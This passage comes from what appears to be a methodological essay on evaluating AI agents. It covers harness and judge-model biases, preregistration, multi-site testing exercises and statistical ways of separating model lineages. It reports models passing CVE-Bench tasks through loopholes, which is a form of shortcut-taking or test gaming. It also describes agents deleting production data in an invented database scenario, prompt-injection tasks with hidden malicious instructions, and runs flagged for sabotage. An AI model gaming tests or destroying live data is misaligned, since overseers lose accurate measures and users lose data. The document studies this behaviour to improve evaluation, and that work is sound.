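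The loopholes in CVE-Bench had a similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and several OpenAI models all passed tasks without using the intended weakness, and the cases clustered on the same few tasks. The models share a readiness to take shortcuts, but how often they took them depended on how many loopholes the benchmark's makers had left open. The same models would have looked better behaved on a tighter test. If two companies reported such results separately, outsiders could identify the common cause only if both disclosed which environment they had used and who had built it.

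### Tests that models build and judge

Language models now help write tests, simulate the people in them and score the results. A model used this way can distort the comparison if it is related to one of the models being tested. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, and an earlier Claude model had written the sycophancy questions. Small choices about prompts or answer formats could therefore have favored Opus.

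If they did, the advantage wasn't uniform, since Opus lost more under map-reduce than any other model. Leaving Opus out reduces the overall map-reduce effect from 7.3 points to 5.6, so that result doesn't depend on Opus, but the much smaller effects of the other two harnesses are no longer statistically significant. Gringras acknowledges that subtler biases could remain.

In Souly and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and produced the tool outputs for all four models, including itself. The harness imitated a version of Claude Code used inside Anthropic, which is a more natural setting for the three Claude models than for GPT-5. The researchers also chose their safety topics partly from earlier sessions probing Sonnet 4.5 and an early Opus 4.5 for unusual behaviour. Those two models refused the tasks far more often than GPT-5. The refusals were real, and the researchers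 encountered two similar ones from Sonnet 4.5 in their own work. But topics chosen from sessions with GPT-5 might have narrowed or reversed the gap.

Judge models raise a similar concern, since Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Gringras used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge the refusal questions and had Opus check a sample. The two judges agreed on 95.4% of the sampled answers by other models. The reported totals imply that they agreed on only 91.6% of Opus's own answers. Opus may have been lenient with itself, or its answers may have been harder to classify, and the totals don't show which.

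A judge model can also make models from different developers look alike. If it was trained on the same forum answers as A, B and C, it may approve every deletion of "orders_old", and the evaluators will record all three agents as careful. This error is harder to notice than a broken template because nothing has malfunctioned. In the database test, a script that checks whether the table still exists would avoid it.

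Judges also raise false alarms. The judge in Souly and colleagues' study flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and found that every one they reviewed was a false alarm.

### A standard harness or a tailored one

Evaluators disagree about what to do. Some, including Zhu and colleagues, want to run all models in one standard harness, which would rule out explanations such as D's confirmation step. Anthropic recommends standardizing the hardware.

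The objection is that the same conditions can suit one model better than another. Devstral-2 lost 28 points when it was switched from one harness to the other, while DeepSWE-preview lost about one. The evaluator's choice of standard harness will therefore largely determine how far apart the models appear. A developer may also have trained its model in the chosen harness or a similar one.

Others would test each model in the harness that brings out its best performance. This is the better way to find out what a model can do, and it is often closer to what customers use. But the results then depend on both the quality of the model and the engineering effort put into its harness. A company with fifty engineers working on its agent product will probably beat one with five, even if their models are equally good. Tailoring the harness also doesn't always improve results much. At its recommended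 temperature, DeepSWE-preview scored only 3 points higher in the harness it had trained in than in the minimal one.

In safety tests, it isn't clear which harness is best for a model. The harness in which D completes the most clean-ups might also be the one in which it deletes the most, because D never stops to ask. An evaluator looking for the worst D might do and a company that wants to know how D behaves as sold would choose different harnesses.

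Kapoor and colleagues use a mixture, with harnesses specialised for each benchmark and a general-purpose one that they also run on three of the nine. Gringras recommends testing every combination of model, prompt and harness that people intend to deploy. That is sensible advice for a buyer, but it doesn't explain why two combinations differ. To find that out, evaluators have to run each model in both harnesses, as in this invented result:

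| | Plain harness | D's product |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 31% | 13% |
| Agent D | 29% | 12% |

Here the product accounts for nearly all of the difference, and A's developer could get most of the benefit by adding a confirmation step. If D had scored 12% and A 31% in both columns, the difference would lie in the models. If D's product does not accept a rival's model, evaluators can build the confirmation step into the plain harness and test both agents with and without it.

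## What preregistration and testing by several teams can correct

Suppose the evaluators who tested A and D in both harnesses publish only two of their four results, 31% for A in the plain harness and 12% for D in its own product. Readers see a 19-point difference and never learn that it almost disappears when both agents use the same harness. The evaluators could do this without meaning to mislead anyone, for example by trying several setups and keeping only the ones that seemed to work best.

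Psychologists had similar trouble with experiments on people. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. While 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were about half as large. Psychologists responded partly by preregistering their studies and running the same experiment in many laboratories at once. AI researchers have begun to adopt both practices.

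### One protocol in many laboratories

The best-known multi-laboratory studies are the Many Labs projects, led by the psychologist Richard Klein. In the first, published in 2014, researchers tested 13 effects on 36 samples with a total of 6,344 participants, using the same script for every sample. Ten effects replicated consistently, one had weak support and two failed, including the claim that seeing an American flag makes people more conservative. Results differed little between participants in the United States and elsewhere, or between those tested in a laboratory and online.

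The second project, published in 2018, tested 28 findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 showed a significant effect in the original direction, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

With many sites, researchers can split each site's result into three parts:

effect measured at a site = average effect + that site's own deviation + chance

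Heterogeneity, usually written τ, is the spread of the site deviations. A large τ means that the effect depends on where and on whom researchers test it. In the second project, 11 of the 28 effects had statistically significant heterogeneity, but τ exceeded 0.20 for only one of them. It is therefore hard to blame a failed finding on the choice of participants.

Each site in Many Labs recruited new people, but the sites in an AI version would all test the same models. If teams in Singapore, London and Nairobi all test agent A, their requests go to the same trained weights. It is as if 36 laboratories had tested the same four people. They would learn a great deal about those four and find out which laboratories had faulty equipment, but they would learn nothing about anyone else.

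In the database test, averaging results from 36 teams could remove much of the effect of differences between sites, but not the effect of the forum advice that A, B and C all learned from, because that advice affects the result at every site. Low heterogeneity across teams would show that they had measured the same thing, but a reader used to Many Labs might mistake it for evidence that the behaviour is general.

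Participants in psychology studies aren't perfectly independent either, since people at different sites can share a language or an education. But psychologists can test whether an effect persists by recruiting in another country. To run a similar test, AI researchers need a frontier model trained on different text, which may not exist.

### The joint exercises of the government institutes

Government testing bodies have come closest to a Many Labs for AI agents, through their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Gringras describes the Network's first joint exercise, from late 2024, in a post about his own study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore each ran the maths benchmark GSM8K on the same model, with eight worked examples in the prompt, and got different results. They traced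 the discrepancy to their different token limits and methods of extracting answers. Multi-site testing is good at finding this kind of problem because, when every team uses the same model and questions, different results point to differences in how the teams ran the test.

The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes work by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and they anonymised the models. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

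For the fraud and leakage strand, the participants assembled 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, and it passed only if it refused. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and the agent passed if it didn't carry out the hidden instruction. The remaining tasks were harmless requests that were vague or carried a risk, such as publishing a list of posts that included a password. The agent passed these if it finished safely or asked for clarification. Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure.

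The two agents were Model A, a larger model with closed weights, and Model B, a smaller one with open weights. They are unrelated to agents A and B in the database example. Seah and colleagues give overall pass rates in figures for six of the nine languages.

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57–60% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
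| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |

Across all nine languages, Model A's pass rate averaged about 46% and ranged from 33% to 57%, while Model B's averaged about 23% and ranged from 14% to 35%. The table gives a range for Model A in English because three national appendices report different figures (57.1%, 59.53% and 60%). Seah and colleagues don't explain the difference. The teams may have differed in how they treated runs they couldn't classify.

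Singapore ran all the main tests, once for each combination of model and language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the ranking of French, Kiswahili, Hindi and Farsi for Model A means very little. The other institutes translated the tasks and judged the transcripts in their own languages. France also tried a different model and a new prompt for the judge models. Korea tested Model A five times at each of eleven temperature settings and found no significant difference.

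Because one team ran the main tests, the strand can't show whether another team would have got the same pass rates. It also can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of the people who handled it. Korea's team compared English and Korean versions of the same tasks and found 50 cases that passed only in English and 9 that passed only in Korean. The agents may have been less safe in Korean, the translated tools may have worked less well, or the Korean annotators may have been stricter. The same confounding occurs when only D's model runs in D's harness.

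Some evidence suggests that annotators affected the results. Seah and colleagues say some annotators tended to force every run into a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked a run as impossible to assess. Teams from Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English annotations, which gives those three teams a common reference point. A stronger design would have several teams judge the same transcripts in each language.

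Model A did better than Model B in every language. That comparison is safer because each language's test used the same translation and annotators for both models. But the models differ in size, openness and presumably training, and because they are unnamed, outsiders can't tell whether they are related.

The participants also tested two judge models, which disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% and 28% of runs on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The judge models were more lenient than the annotators in most languages, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese. A study that used only judge models could therefore have found a difference between languages that was caused by the judge.

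### What the cybersecurity teams shared and what they varied

In the cybersecurity strand, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-weight agents, Models E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and access to the command line and Python. Each team then varied different settings, such as the temperature, the prompt or the tools.

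The baseline could have served as a small Many Labs study, with each team's results reported side by side. But the published analysis compares models, benchmarks and settings, and its statistical model has no term for the team. The later variations test how sensitive these two agents are to particular settings. They can't show how well one team reproduces another's result, because the teams changed different things.

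The analysis found that the choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on success, partly because agents that lost the Python tool could still run Python from the command line. Higher temperatures reduced Model E's success rate but not Model F's. The report's list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error.

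A common protocol can also spread a mistake. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another task, both agents couldn't download a file that was available in an ordinary browser, and they failed all ten attempts. Running the same code at more sites would have made the wrong figures look more certain without correcting them.

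Teams can guard against this by writing some of the software independently. In the database test, three teams might each run a shared version of the scenario and also build their own from a written description. If all three teams measure a deletion rate of 31% in the shared version, but two of them measure 4% in their own, something in the shared code probably causes the deletions. However, the teams' own versions will differ in small ways, and the teams will have to find out which differences matter.

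### Choices that researchers can make after seeing results

Extra sites help little if researchers choose what to report after seeing the results. Vaccaro lists about thirty choices a researcher can make in running an experiment on AI agents, including the model and its version, the temperature, the memory settings, the available tools, the wording of the prompt, the number of runs, how to handle refusals, and which conditions to report. Most of these have no obviously correct value, and readers usually see only the final combination.

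To show how much the choices can matter, she tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. In people, anchoring is among the most reliable findings in psychology, and it replicated strongly in the first Many Labs project. Her design combined nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment.

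For each version, she calculated an index that is positive when estimates move towards the anchor, zero when the anchor has no effect, and negative when estimates move away from it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' scores ranged from clearly negative to above 1. A researcher could have picked a version that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and defended any of these designs as reasonable.

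The spread probably overstates how much freedom researchers have to mislead, because it includes differences between nine models and five questions, and some of these may be real. For example, one model may anchor while another doesn't. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and makes no claim about whether language models anchor in general.

She also points out that a researcher could report consistent anchoring "across three models from different families" after choosing those three from a larger set. Nine models can form 84 trios, so a trio that agrees isn't hard to find. Even if the models were fully independent, their agreement would mean little if the researcher had left out the ones that disagreed.

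False attribution can arise in the same way. Suppose A and D are equally careful, and an evaluator tries 20 wordings of the clean-up request with fresh runs for each. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The evaluator can then write that D behaves differently from A and mention only the wording that produced the difference.

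Vaccaro proposes a registration template for such experiments. Researchers would state the exact model versions, settings, prompts and exclusion rules, and the test that decides the main question. To claim that a result holds across models or wordings, they would list all of them in advance and report every one. They would also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. Trying fifteen wordings isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know that the final one may have been chosen because it worked.

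Plans can include decisions that depend on early data, as long as researchers write the rule before they see the data. In one of her examples, researchers agree to use harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

None of this removes a confounder that is part of the plan, such as running only D in D's own product.

### A registered study that changed along the way

For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested six models in four configurations, Gringras registered his hypotheses, scoring rules and main analysis before collecting data. He then discovered that the questions he had chosen to test sycophancy instead asked about facts, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. He registered an addendum with 500 questions in which a user expresses an opinion, and kept the old set as a control.

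By then, he had already collected some data with the wrong questions, so the sycophancy results are slightly weaker as a planned test than those from the original benchmarks. But because the first plan was public, readers can see that he changed it and why.

He had made one prediction for each of the four benchmarks, and only one held up. He predicted that a second copy of the model acting as critic would reduce sycophancy, and it did, by 2.1 percentage points, on the benchmark he had added later. He expected the critic to cause more needless refusals, but the rate rose only from 30.9% to 32.0%, which could be chance. He expected TruthfulQA scores to stay the same in every harness, but they fell sharply under map-reduce. He had also predicted that safety would decline steadily as harnesses became more complex, but nearly all of the decline came with map-reduce. Without the registration, he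 could have presented the map-reduce result as what he had been looking for.

The October 2026 version of the paper lists nine departures from the plan and marks four as resolved. One of these concerned refusals, for which the plan called for a judge model but an earlier version of the paper used a program that searched for typical phrases. The two methods agreed poorly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The registered plan gave Gringras a fixed rule to go back to, and he reports that the phrase search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

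Other departures from the plan remain. He had planned to analyse the data in 1,000 to 2,000 ways to see how far the conclusions depended on his choices, but the main set contains 18 analyses and an exploratory set contains 384. A configuration error also gave the harnesses half the planned output limit.

Preregistration did not prevent a serious mix-up between models. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the author's account of an earlier version of the study, reports that Gemini resisted sycophancy in only 6.0% of cases, the lowest figure of the six models. The study was supposed to test Gemini 3 Pro, but an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced all 2,000 of those records, so the October paper removes them. Until then, readers had every reason to attribute the 6.0% to the newer model. The error could be found only by checking which model had answered.

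The label "preregistered" can also mean different things. In the post, Gringras calls his comparison of answer formats a separately preregistered, confirmatory experiment. The October paper calls it exploratory, with a design that he froze before collecting the data. He separately registered his experiment on how forcefully a harness prompts for a bias check, with a plan to use new questions. But all 600 questions overlapped with the main study, and he didn't run the statistical tests he had registered. He discloses all of this, but readers have to compare the plan with the paper to judge how much weight to give the label.

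### What a protocol for agents should fix

A preregistration for an agent test needs to cover more than one for a question-and-answer test, because more can happen in a run. For the database test, the teams might agree on the following before anyone collects data.

| Item | What the teams fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions, hosting companies and test dates |
| Harness | Code version, full instructions, how it shortens a long record and how it handles badly formed commands |
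| Tools | What each command returns, including errors, and whether anything asks for confirmation |
| Scenarios | How many, who writes them, and a control version of each in which the clean-up can't harm live data |
| Budget | Limits on steps, tokens and time, and how to count a run that reaches one |
| Exclusions | Which failures the teams rerun or drop |
| Scoring | A script that checks whether every production table still exists, plus the version and prompt of any judge model |
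| Lineages | Which models count as related, and on what evidence |
| Contrary result | What outcome would count against each claim |

When Model E failed a Cybench task in the joint exercise, it had used up its token budget about 81% of the time, compared with 19% for Model F, which often gave up early. If the budget runs out before a slow agent reaches "orders_old", the script will record the run as safe. The teams could report such runs separately or set the budget high enough that they are rare.

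Exclusion rules can change the direction of a result. On Gringras's multiple-choice questions, the ReAct harness lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and raised it by 0.6 when he left them out. Both effects are small, but an evaluator who chose the rule after seeing the results could report either. In the database test, the teams could rerun any session in which the database connection failed, and have someone who doesn't know whether the agent deleted anything identify those sessions.

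Vaccaro's proposal asks researchers to list their models but not to say how the models are related, so it lacks the entry on lineages. That entry matters whenever the number of models is part of the argument. If D's developer built D from B's released weights, the four agents come from at most three separately pretrained models. An evaluator who hopes to show generality will be tempted to count four, and a sceptic may count one because all of them learned from the same web text. Nobody knows which count is right, so the teams could register both a narrow and a broad definition of a lineage and report their conclusions under each.

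The teams should also state in advance which results would prove them wrong. Someone who claims that D's training makes it more careful might agree to drop the claim if D's deletion rate in the plain harness, averaged over all scenarios and sites, is less than 5 percentage points below A's. Someone who claims that current agents in general delete live data might set a minimum difference between the hazard and control versions, and accept that any lineage below it is an exception. If no result could separate the effect of D's pretraining from that of its post-training, the teams should state that in the protocol.

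### Updates, leaks and cost

Developers can change a model without changing its name, so a model may change during a study that takes months. Vaccaro recommends recording access dates and keeping complete logs, because behaviour may shift even under a fixed version identifier. Logs record what the model did, but they can't restore the old version. If one site tests in March and another in June, a difference in their results could come from the site or from an update. The sites could test during the same week, and each could repeat a small fixed set of tasks at the beginning and end to check for changes. Open weights avoid most of the problem, since every site can check that it has the same file.

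Publishing the exact prompts in advance may also let later models learn the scenario from them. Evaluators can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the text, and release the text after testing. This protects the scenario from web crawlers, but not from the developers of closed models, who receive the prompts through their own servers. Each extra testing site also adds people who could leak the scenario. The joint exercise drew nearly all of its tasks from public benchmarks, so its agents may already have learned from some of them.

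Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because they make it easier to search for a version that works. She is replying to Horton and colleagues, whom she quotes as writing in 2023 that they saw little benefit in preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Her argument is convincing for short questions but less so for long agentic tests, where the expense already discourages people from trying hundreds of versions.

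Expense is a bigger obstacle to using several sites. Kapoor and colleagues' agent runs cost about $1.84 each. At that price, testing four agents in two harnesses on ten scenarios, with 100 runs of each combination at each of three sites, would take 24,000 runs and cost about $44,000. People also need time to read the transcripts, and the main tests of fraud and leakage in the joint exercise produced about 2,800 of them, even with a single run per task. If two sites already agree, evaluators with a fixed budget will often learn more from new scenarios than from a third site.

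A dishonest or impatient researcher can also run the whole experiment in private, keep the version that works, and register it as new. Psychologists can do this too, but they have to recruit people first, which is slow and leaves records. The template asks researchers to declare that they haven't begun collecting data, which makes cheating riskier but doesn't prevent it. A second team offers better protection if it writes its own scenarios after the first team has registered, because the first team can't have tuned its prompts to scenarios that didn't yet exist.

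### Room for exploration

A strict plan could discourage people from following up on surprises. Some of the most useful results in this field were unplanned. Gringras discovered that map-reduce was dropping the answer options only because he looked into an effect he hadn't expected. In the British institute's cybersecurity challenge, the agents' unsanctioned actions mattered most.

Registration doesn't forbid this kind of work. Vaccaro would have researchers label it as exploratory and then confirm the findings in a new registered study. She wants conferences to ask whether authors registered their experiments, and to expect thorough robustness checks from those who didn't. But evaluators who find a possible danger shouldn't wait for confirmation before warning people, because one well-documented run is enough to show that an agent can do something harmful. Claims about how often it happens,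 or which developer's training is responsible, still need to be confirmed in a registered study.

### Rerunning old tests on new models

Even a careful preregistered result soon describes models that few people use, so evaluators could rerun published safety experiments whenever a developer releases a new model. Gringras has released his code for this purpose, and he asks for an independent team to replicate his work with software built using a model other than Claude.

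His post also makes claims that others can test, including that map-reduce lowers scores on multiple-choice safety tests by about 7 points. He says anyone can replicate this with "any frontier model", but his October figures show why a rerun needs more than one. On the multiple-choice questions, the loss was 23.1 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 14.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 1.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.0 for Llama 4. If a team reran the test on one new model and found a loss of 1 point, it couldn't tell whether the claim had failed or the model resembled Llama 4 in this respect.

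A programme that regularly reruns the tests would need to include some old models each time. If a team tests only the new release, any change in scores could come from the model or from updates to the harness and the judge. If an open-weight model from the previous round still gets its old score, the setup has probably stayed the same. The programme would also need to hold back some unpublished scenarios, in case new models had learned the old ones.

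The international network could run such a programme, since it has the staff and the languages and has already run three exercises. It would have to start naming the models, though, because outsiders can't track a model across exercises when they know it only as Model A.

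## Separating pretraining from post-training in the analysis

Suppose three teams run the same registered test in one harness, and all three find that agent A deletes production data in about 40% of runs and agent D in about 10%. The teams have controlled for the harness, the site and chance as well as anyone could, and now want to know how much of the 30-point gap comes from pretraining and how much from post-training.

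Agent tests that compare models from different developers can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training if each developer supplies only one base model with one post-training recipe. If two developers' models differ by 30 points, for example, any pretraining and post-training effects that add up to 30 fit the data equally well.

Testing more developers doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, because each added developer brings one new measurement and two new unknowns. With six developers, the teams have six deletion rates but 11 unknowns, even without interactions: an overall average, five differences between base models and five differences between post-training recipes. Testing several models from one developer would help if two of them shared a base model, since the gap between those two would come from post-training. But outsiders usually can't tell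 whether a new release is a new base model or a new recipe on the old one.

### Crossing two base models with two recipes

With open weights, researchers can make the swap themselves. They take two base models, X and Y, and train each with two recipes, P and Q. Here is an invented set of deletion rates for the four agents:

| | Recipe P | Recipe Q |
|---|---|---|
| Base X | 40% | 15% |
| Base Y | 35% | 10% |

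Switching from recipe P to Q lowers the rate by 25 points on either base, and switching from base X to Y lowers it by 5 points under either recipe. Someone who compared only XP with YQ would see rates of 40% and 10%. Results from the other two agents, XQ and YP, show that 25 of the 30 points come from the recipe and 5 from the base.

The four rates could also have looked like this:

| | Recipe P | Recipe Q |
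|---|---|---|
| Base X | 40% | 10% |
| Base Y | 10% | 10% |

XP and YQ are still 30 points apart, but now the gap belongs to the combination of X and P. Perhaps only X has learned to drop tables with "old" in their names, and only P rewards finishing the job without asking. Replacing either one solves the whole problem. A standard analysis would average over the rows and columns and report a base effect of 15 points and a recipe effect of 15 points, although neither change ever moves the rate by 15 points. The interaction is a better guide:

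interaction = (XP − XQ) − (YP − YQ)

It is 0 in the first table and 30 points in the second.

Whether effects add up also depends on the scale. In the first table, they add up in percentage points. But choosing P over Q multiplies the odds of a deletion by 3.8 on X and by 4.8 on Y, so the effects interact slightly in log-odds. This interaction would vanish if YQ were 12.5% instead of 10%. Neither scale is wrong, but researchers should choose one before they see the results. In the second table the choice hardly matters, because no rescaling that keeps the rates in order can remove the interaction.

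Detecting small effects takes many runs. With 100 runs for each agent in the first table, the standard error is about 4 points for the base and recipe effects and about 8 points for the interaction. The recipe effect would be clear, but the 5-point base effect could easily be chance. Researchers would need about 275 runs per agent for the base effect to reach two standard errors.

Of the studies described earlier, Del Pinal and colleagues' is closest to this design, but it didn't cleanly cross models with recipes because each model wrote its own training replies. Training with the subordinate recipe instead of the virtuous one multiplied the odds of a harmful authorisation by about 3 on Mistral and 18 on Qwen, so the large interaction in percentage points also appears in log-odds.

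To cross base models with post-training recipes cleanly, researchers need recipes they can apply unchanged to each model. This is easy when the recipe is a fixed file of examples. In reinforcement learning, however, a model learns from its own attempts, so the same rewards produce different training data for base models X and Y. Researchers can keep the rewards, tasks and number of steps the same, but part of the recipe will always depend on the base model.

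### Mixed models and the number of lineages

The teams also want to generalise beyond the scenarios and models they tested. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) show how easily such generalisations fail. They asked GPT-4 how often "mango" appeared in lists of 15 fruits. It was right 61.2% of the time with one wording and 88.6% with another that meant the same thing. Each figure came from 500 lists, so the usual margin of error was 3 or 4 points, but that margin accounts only for the choice of lists. Newer models presumably count better, but researchers can still make the same mistake of treating one wording or task as if it could stand for all the others, which psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy.

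A mixed model is the usual statistical remedy. It combines fixed effects, for the particular things researchers want to compare, with random effects, for things they regard as a sample from a larger population. The spread of each random effect gives a variance component. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, uses this form:

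score = average + model + subject + question + noise

The mixed model treats the language model as a fixed effect and subjects and questions as random effects. The analysis compared six small, older open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. When each of the 15 possible pairs was tested separately, five differed significantly, but only three still did after a correction for multiple comparisons. One of those three fell just short of significance in the mixed model (p = 0.0034, with a cutoff of 0.0033).

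The equation has no term for lineage, although five of the six models belong to two families. Mistral's 7B base model scored highest, at 29.1%, and its first instruction-tuned version scored lowest, at 23.8%, so the largest gap in the comparison is within one lineage. In the Yi family, the chat version scored 1.8 points higher than the base model. These are exam scores, but they show that a term for "model" explains little by itself.

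*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance further. It tests seven open models from four providers on benchmarks in more than 60 languages. On language understanding, the choice of model accounted for 66.7% of the variance. On reasoning, the combination of benchmark and model accounted for 46.3%, more than the model alone. The analysis has no term for provider either, and the models range from 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters, so the 66.7% combines the effects of size, pretraining and post-training.

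They also did something evaluators could copy. They measured how much languages differ, added known features of each language, such as its script, and measured how much of that variance disappeared:

share explained = 1 − (variance left after adding the features / variance before)

It came to 79% for understanding and 92% for reasoning. Evaluators could add disclosed facts about each model to their analysis, such as its base model or whether its training recipe rewards asking first, and measure how much of the variance between models these facts explain. But Uppadhyay and colleagues had data on dozens of languages, while a typical agent study has only a handful of models.

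For the database test, the teams could write

log-odds of deletion = average + lineage + model within lineage + task + site + harness + interactions

and treat lineages, tasks and sites as random. If they want to say something about current agents in general, the number of lineages soon matters more than anything else. Let σ_L be the standard deviation between lineages and σ_S the standard deviation between sites, both as proportions. If every site tests every lineage, and there is no other noise, the standard error of the average deletion rate over L lineages and S sites is

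SE = √(σ_L²/L + σ_S²/S)

With σ_L = 0.10 and σ_S = 0.06, this gives:

| Lineages | Sites | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.048 |

Doubling the number of sites barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 0.058 with unlimited sites, because adding levels of one factor shrinks only that factor's part of the error. Didenko and colleagues cite an example in which increasing the repeats of each question from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

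Text that every lineage learned from adds nothing to σ_L, so the standard error covers only lineages trained on much the same web text.

The teams also have to estimate σ_L from very few lineages, which makes the estimate imprecise. Suppose three lineages have deletion rates with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the rates follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 5 to 63 points. The upper end is impossible, since percentages can't have a standard deviation above 50. With four lineages the interval is 6 to 37 points, and with 20 it is 8 to 15. Didenko and colleagues give about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for clustering, and there may not be 50 separate lineages of capable agents.

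Mandujano Reyes warns that a mixed model fitted to weakly clustered yes-or-no data can estimate the variance between groups as exactly zero, and says this happened in his own first attempt. The software then treats related observations as independent without a warning. With three or four lineages, it is more honest to assume several values of σ_L, say 5, 10 and 20 points, and report the conclusion under each.

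### Family trees

Biologists who compare species have had the same problem with shared ancestry. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes how biologists first dealt with it by discarding data, for instance by keeping one species from each group. Many linguists still work this way. In AI, that would mean testing one model per lineage, which would leave very few models.

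In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein found a way to keep all the data. Two sister species may resemble each other because of their common ancestors, but any difference between them must have arisen after they split. Differences between sisters are therefore independent of what happened elsewhere in the tree, so ordinary statistical methods can be used on them. The same reasoning applies to XP and XQ. Both agents are built on base model X, so any difference between them arose after pretraining.

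Phylogenetic regression extends the idea to a whole family tree. It is an ordinary regression, such as

deletion rate = a + b × (amount of training to ask first) + error

except that related models may have similar errors. In one common version, the correlation between two relatives' errors is e^(−λt), where t is the length of the path between them in the tree and λ is how quickly a trait loses the traces of its past.

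Jäger used this approach to test the apparent link between a language's number of speakers and its number of sounds. Treating 1,182 languages as independent, he found a correlation of 0.39. When he included the family tree in the model, the correlation between whole families was 0.58, but changes in the two traits along the tree's branches had a correlation of −0.04, which could be zero. He concludes that population size doesn't directly affect the number of sounds. But the tendency of languages with more prefixes to have prepositions held both between families and along the branches, where the correlation was 0.35.

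An evaluator with 60 open models could do a similar analysis by comparing models built on the same base model. Models whose post-training recipes reward asking first may delete less than the others across the whole set. If that difference disappears among models with the same base, the recipe probably isn't the reason for it.

The method needs a correct tree and a realistic model of how traits change along it. Closed models have no published tree. Even with a tree, branch length has no obvious unit. Biologists can use time, but a model can change more in a short final stage of training than in months of pretraining, as Tice and colleagues found when they added a little text about well-behaved AI at the end.

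Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, causes a different failure. If D's developer trained it on B's outputs, D inherits habits from two sources, but a tree allows each model only one parent. Linguists call the equivalent in languages "borrowing", and Jäger says controlling for ancestry doesn't account for it. If the developer never mentions the distillation, the analysis treats D as a distant relative of B and counts their agreement as independent evidence.

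Sample size is also an obstacle. According to Macklin-Cordes and Round, one common measure of how closely a trait follows the tree is unreliable with fewer than 20 species, and another, for yes-or-no traits, needs more than 50. They also explain how to test how much a result depends on assumptions about ancestry. Evaluators could do this by running the analysis once with D as an independent lineage and once with D as a descendant of B.

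### Weights for near-duplicates

Climate scientists often average the projections of many models, although research centres borrow code from one another. Some therefore give less weight to a model that has close relatives in the collection. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use the same idea for benchmarks, so that five nearly identical maths tests don't count five times in a ranking. Applied to AI models, their formula is

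weight of model i = 1 / Σ k(d_ij), with k(d) = e^(−d²/2h²)

where d_ij is the distance between models i and j, h sets how close two models must be to count as relatives, and the sum runs over all the models, including i itself. An identical copy adds 1 to the sum, and a very distant model adds almost nothing.

In the original version of the database example, the deletion rates were 31%, 27%, 33% and 12%, which average about 26%. If A, B and C are practically the same model and D is unrelated, A, B and C each get a weight of one-third and D gets a weight of 1. The weighted average is 21%, and the effective number of models is two.

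When Lin and Lin listed some benchmarks several times, models moved by an average of 0.63 places in the weighted ranking and 1.95 in the unweighted one. The weights limited the effect of double counting, but they didn't add information that made the ranking better at predicting results on held-out benchmarks.

The method assumes that the distance between two models reflects how much of their origin they share. If evaluators calculate distances from developers' disclosures, they will treat related models as independent whenever a developer leaves out the relationship. An undisclosed student of B, for example, would get full weight as a separate model. If all the models share web text to the same degree, they get equal weight and the average doesn't change.

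Lin and Lin also tested their method by holding back whole families of related benchmarks. Evaluators could adapt this check by fitting their explanation to all lineages but one and testing whether it predicts the one left out. This would show whether a claim depends on a single lineage, though any text that all the lineages share would make every prediction more accurate.

### Similarity measured from outputs

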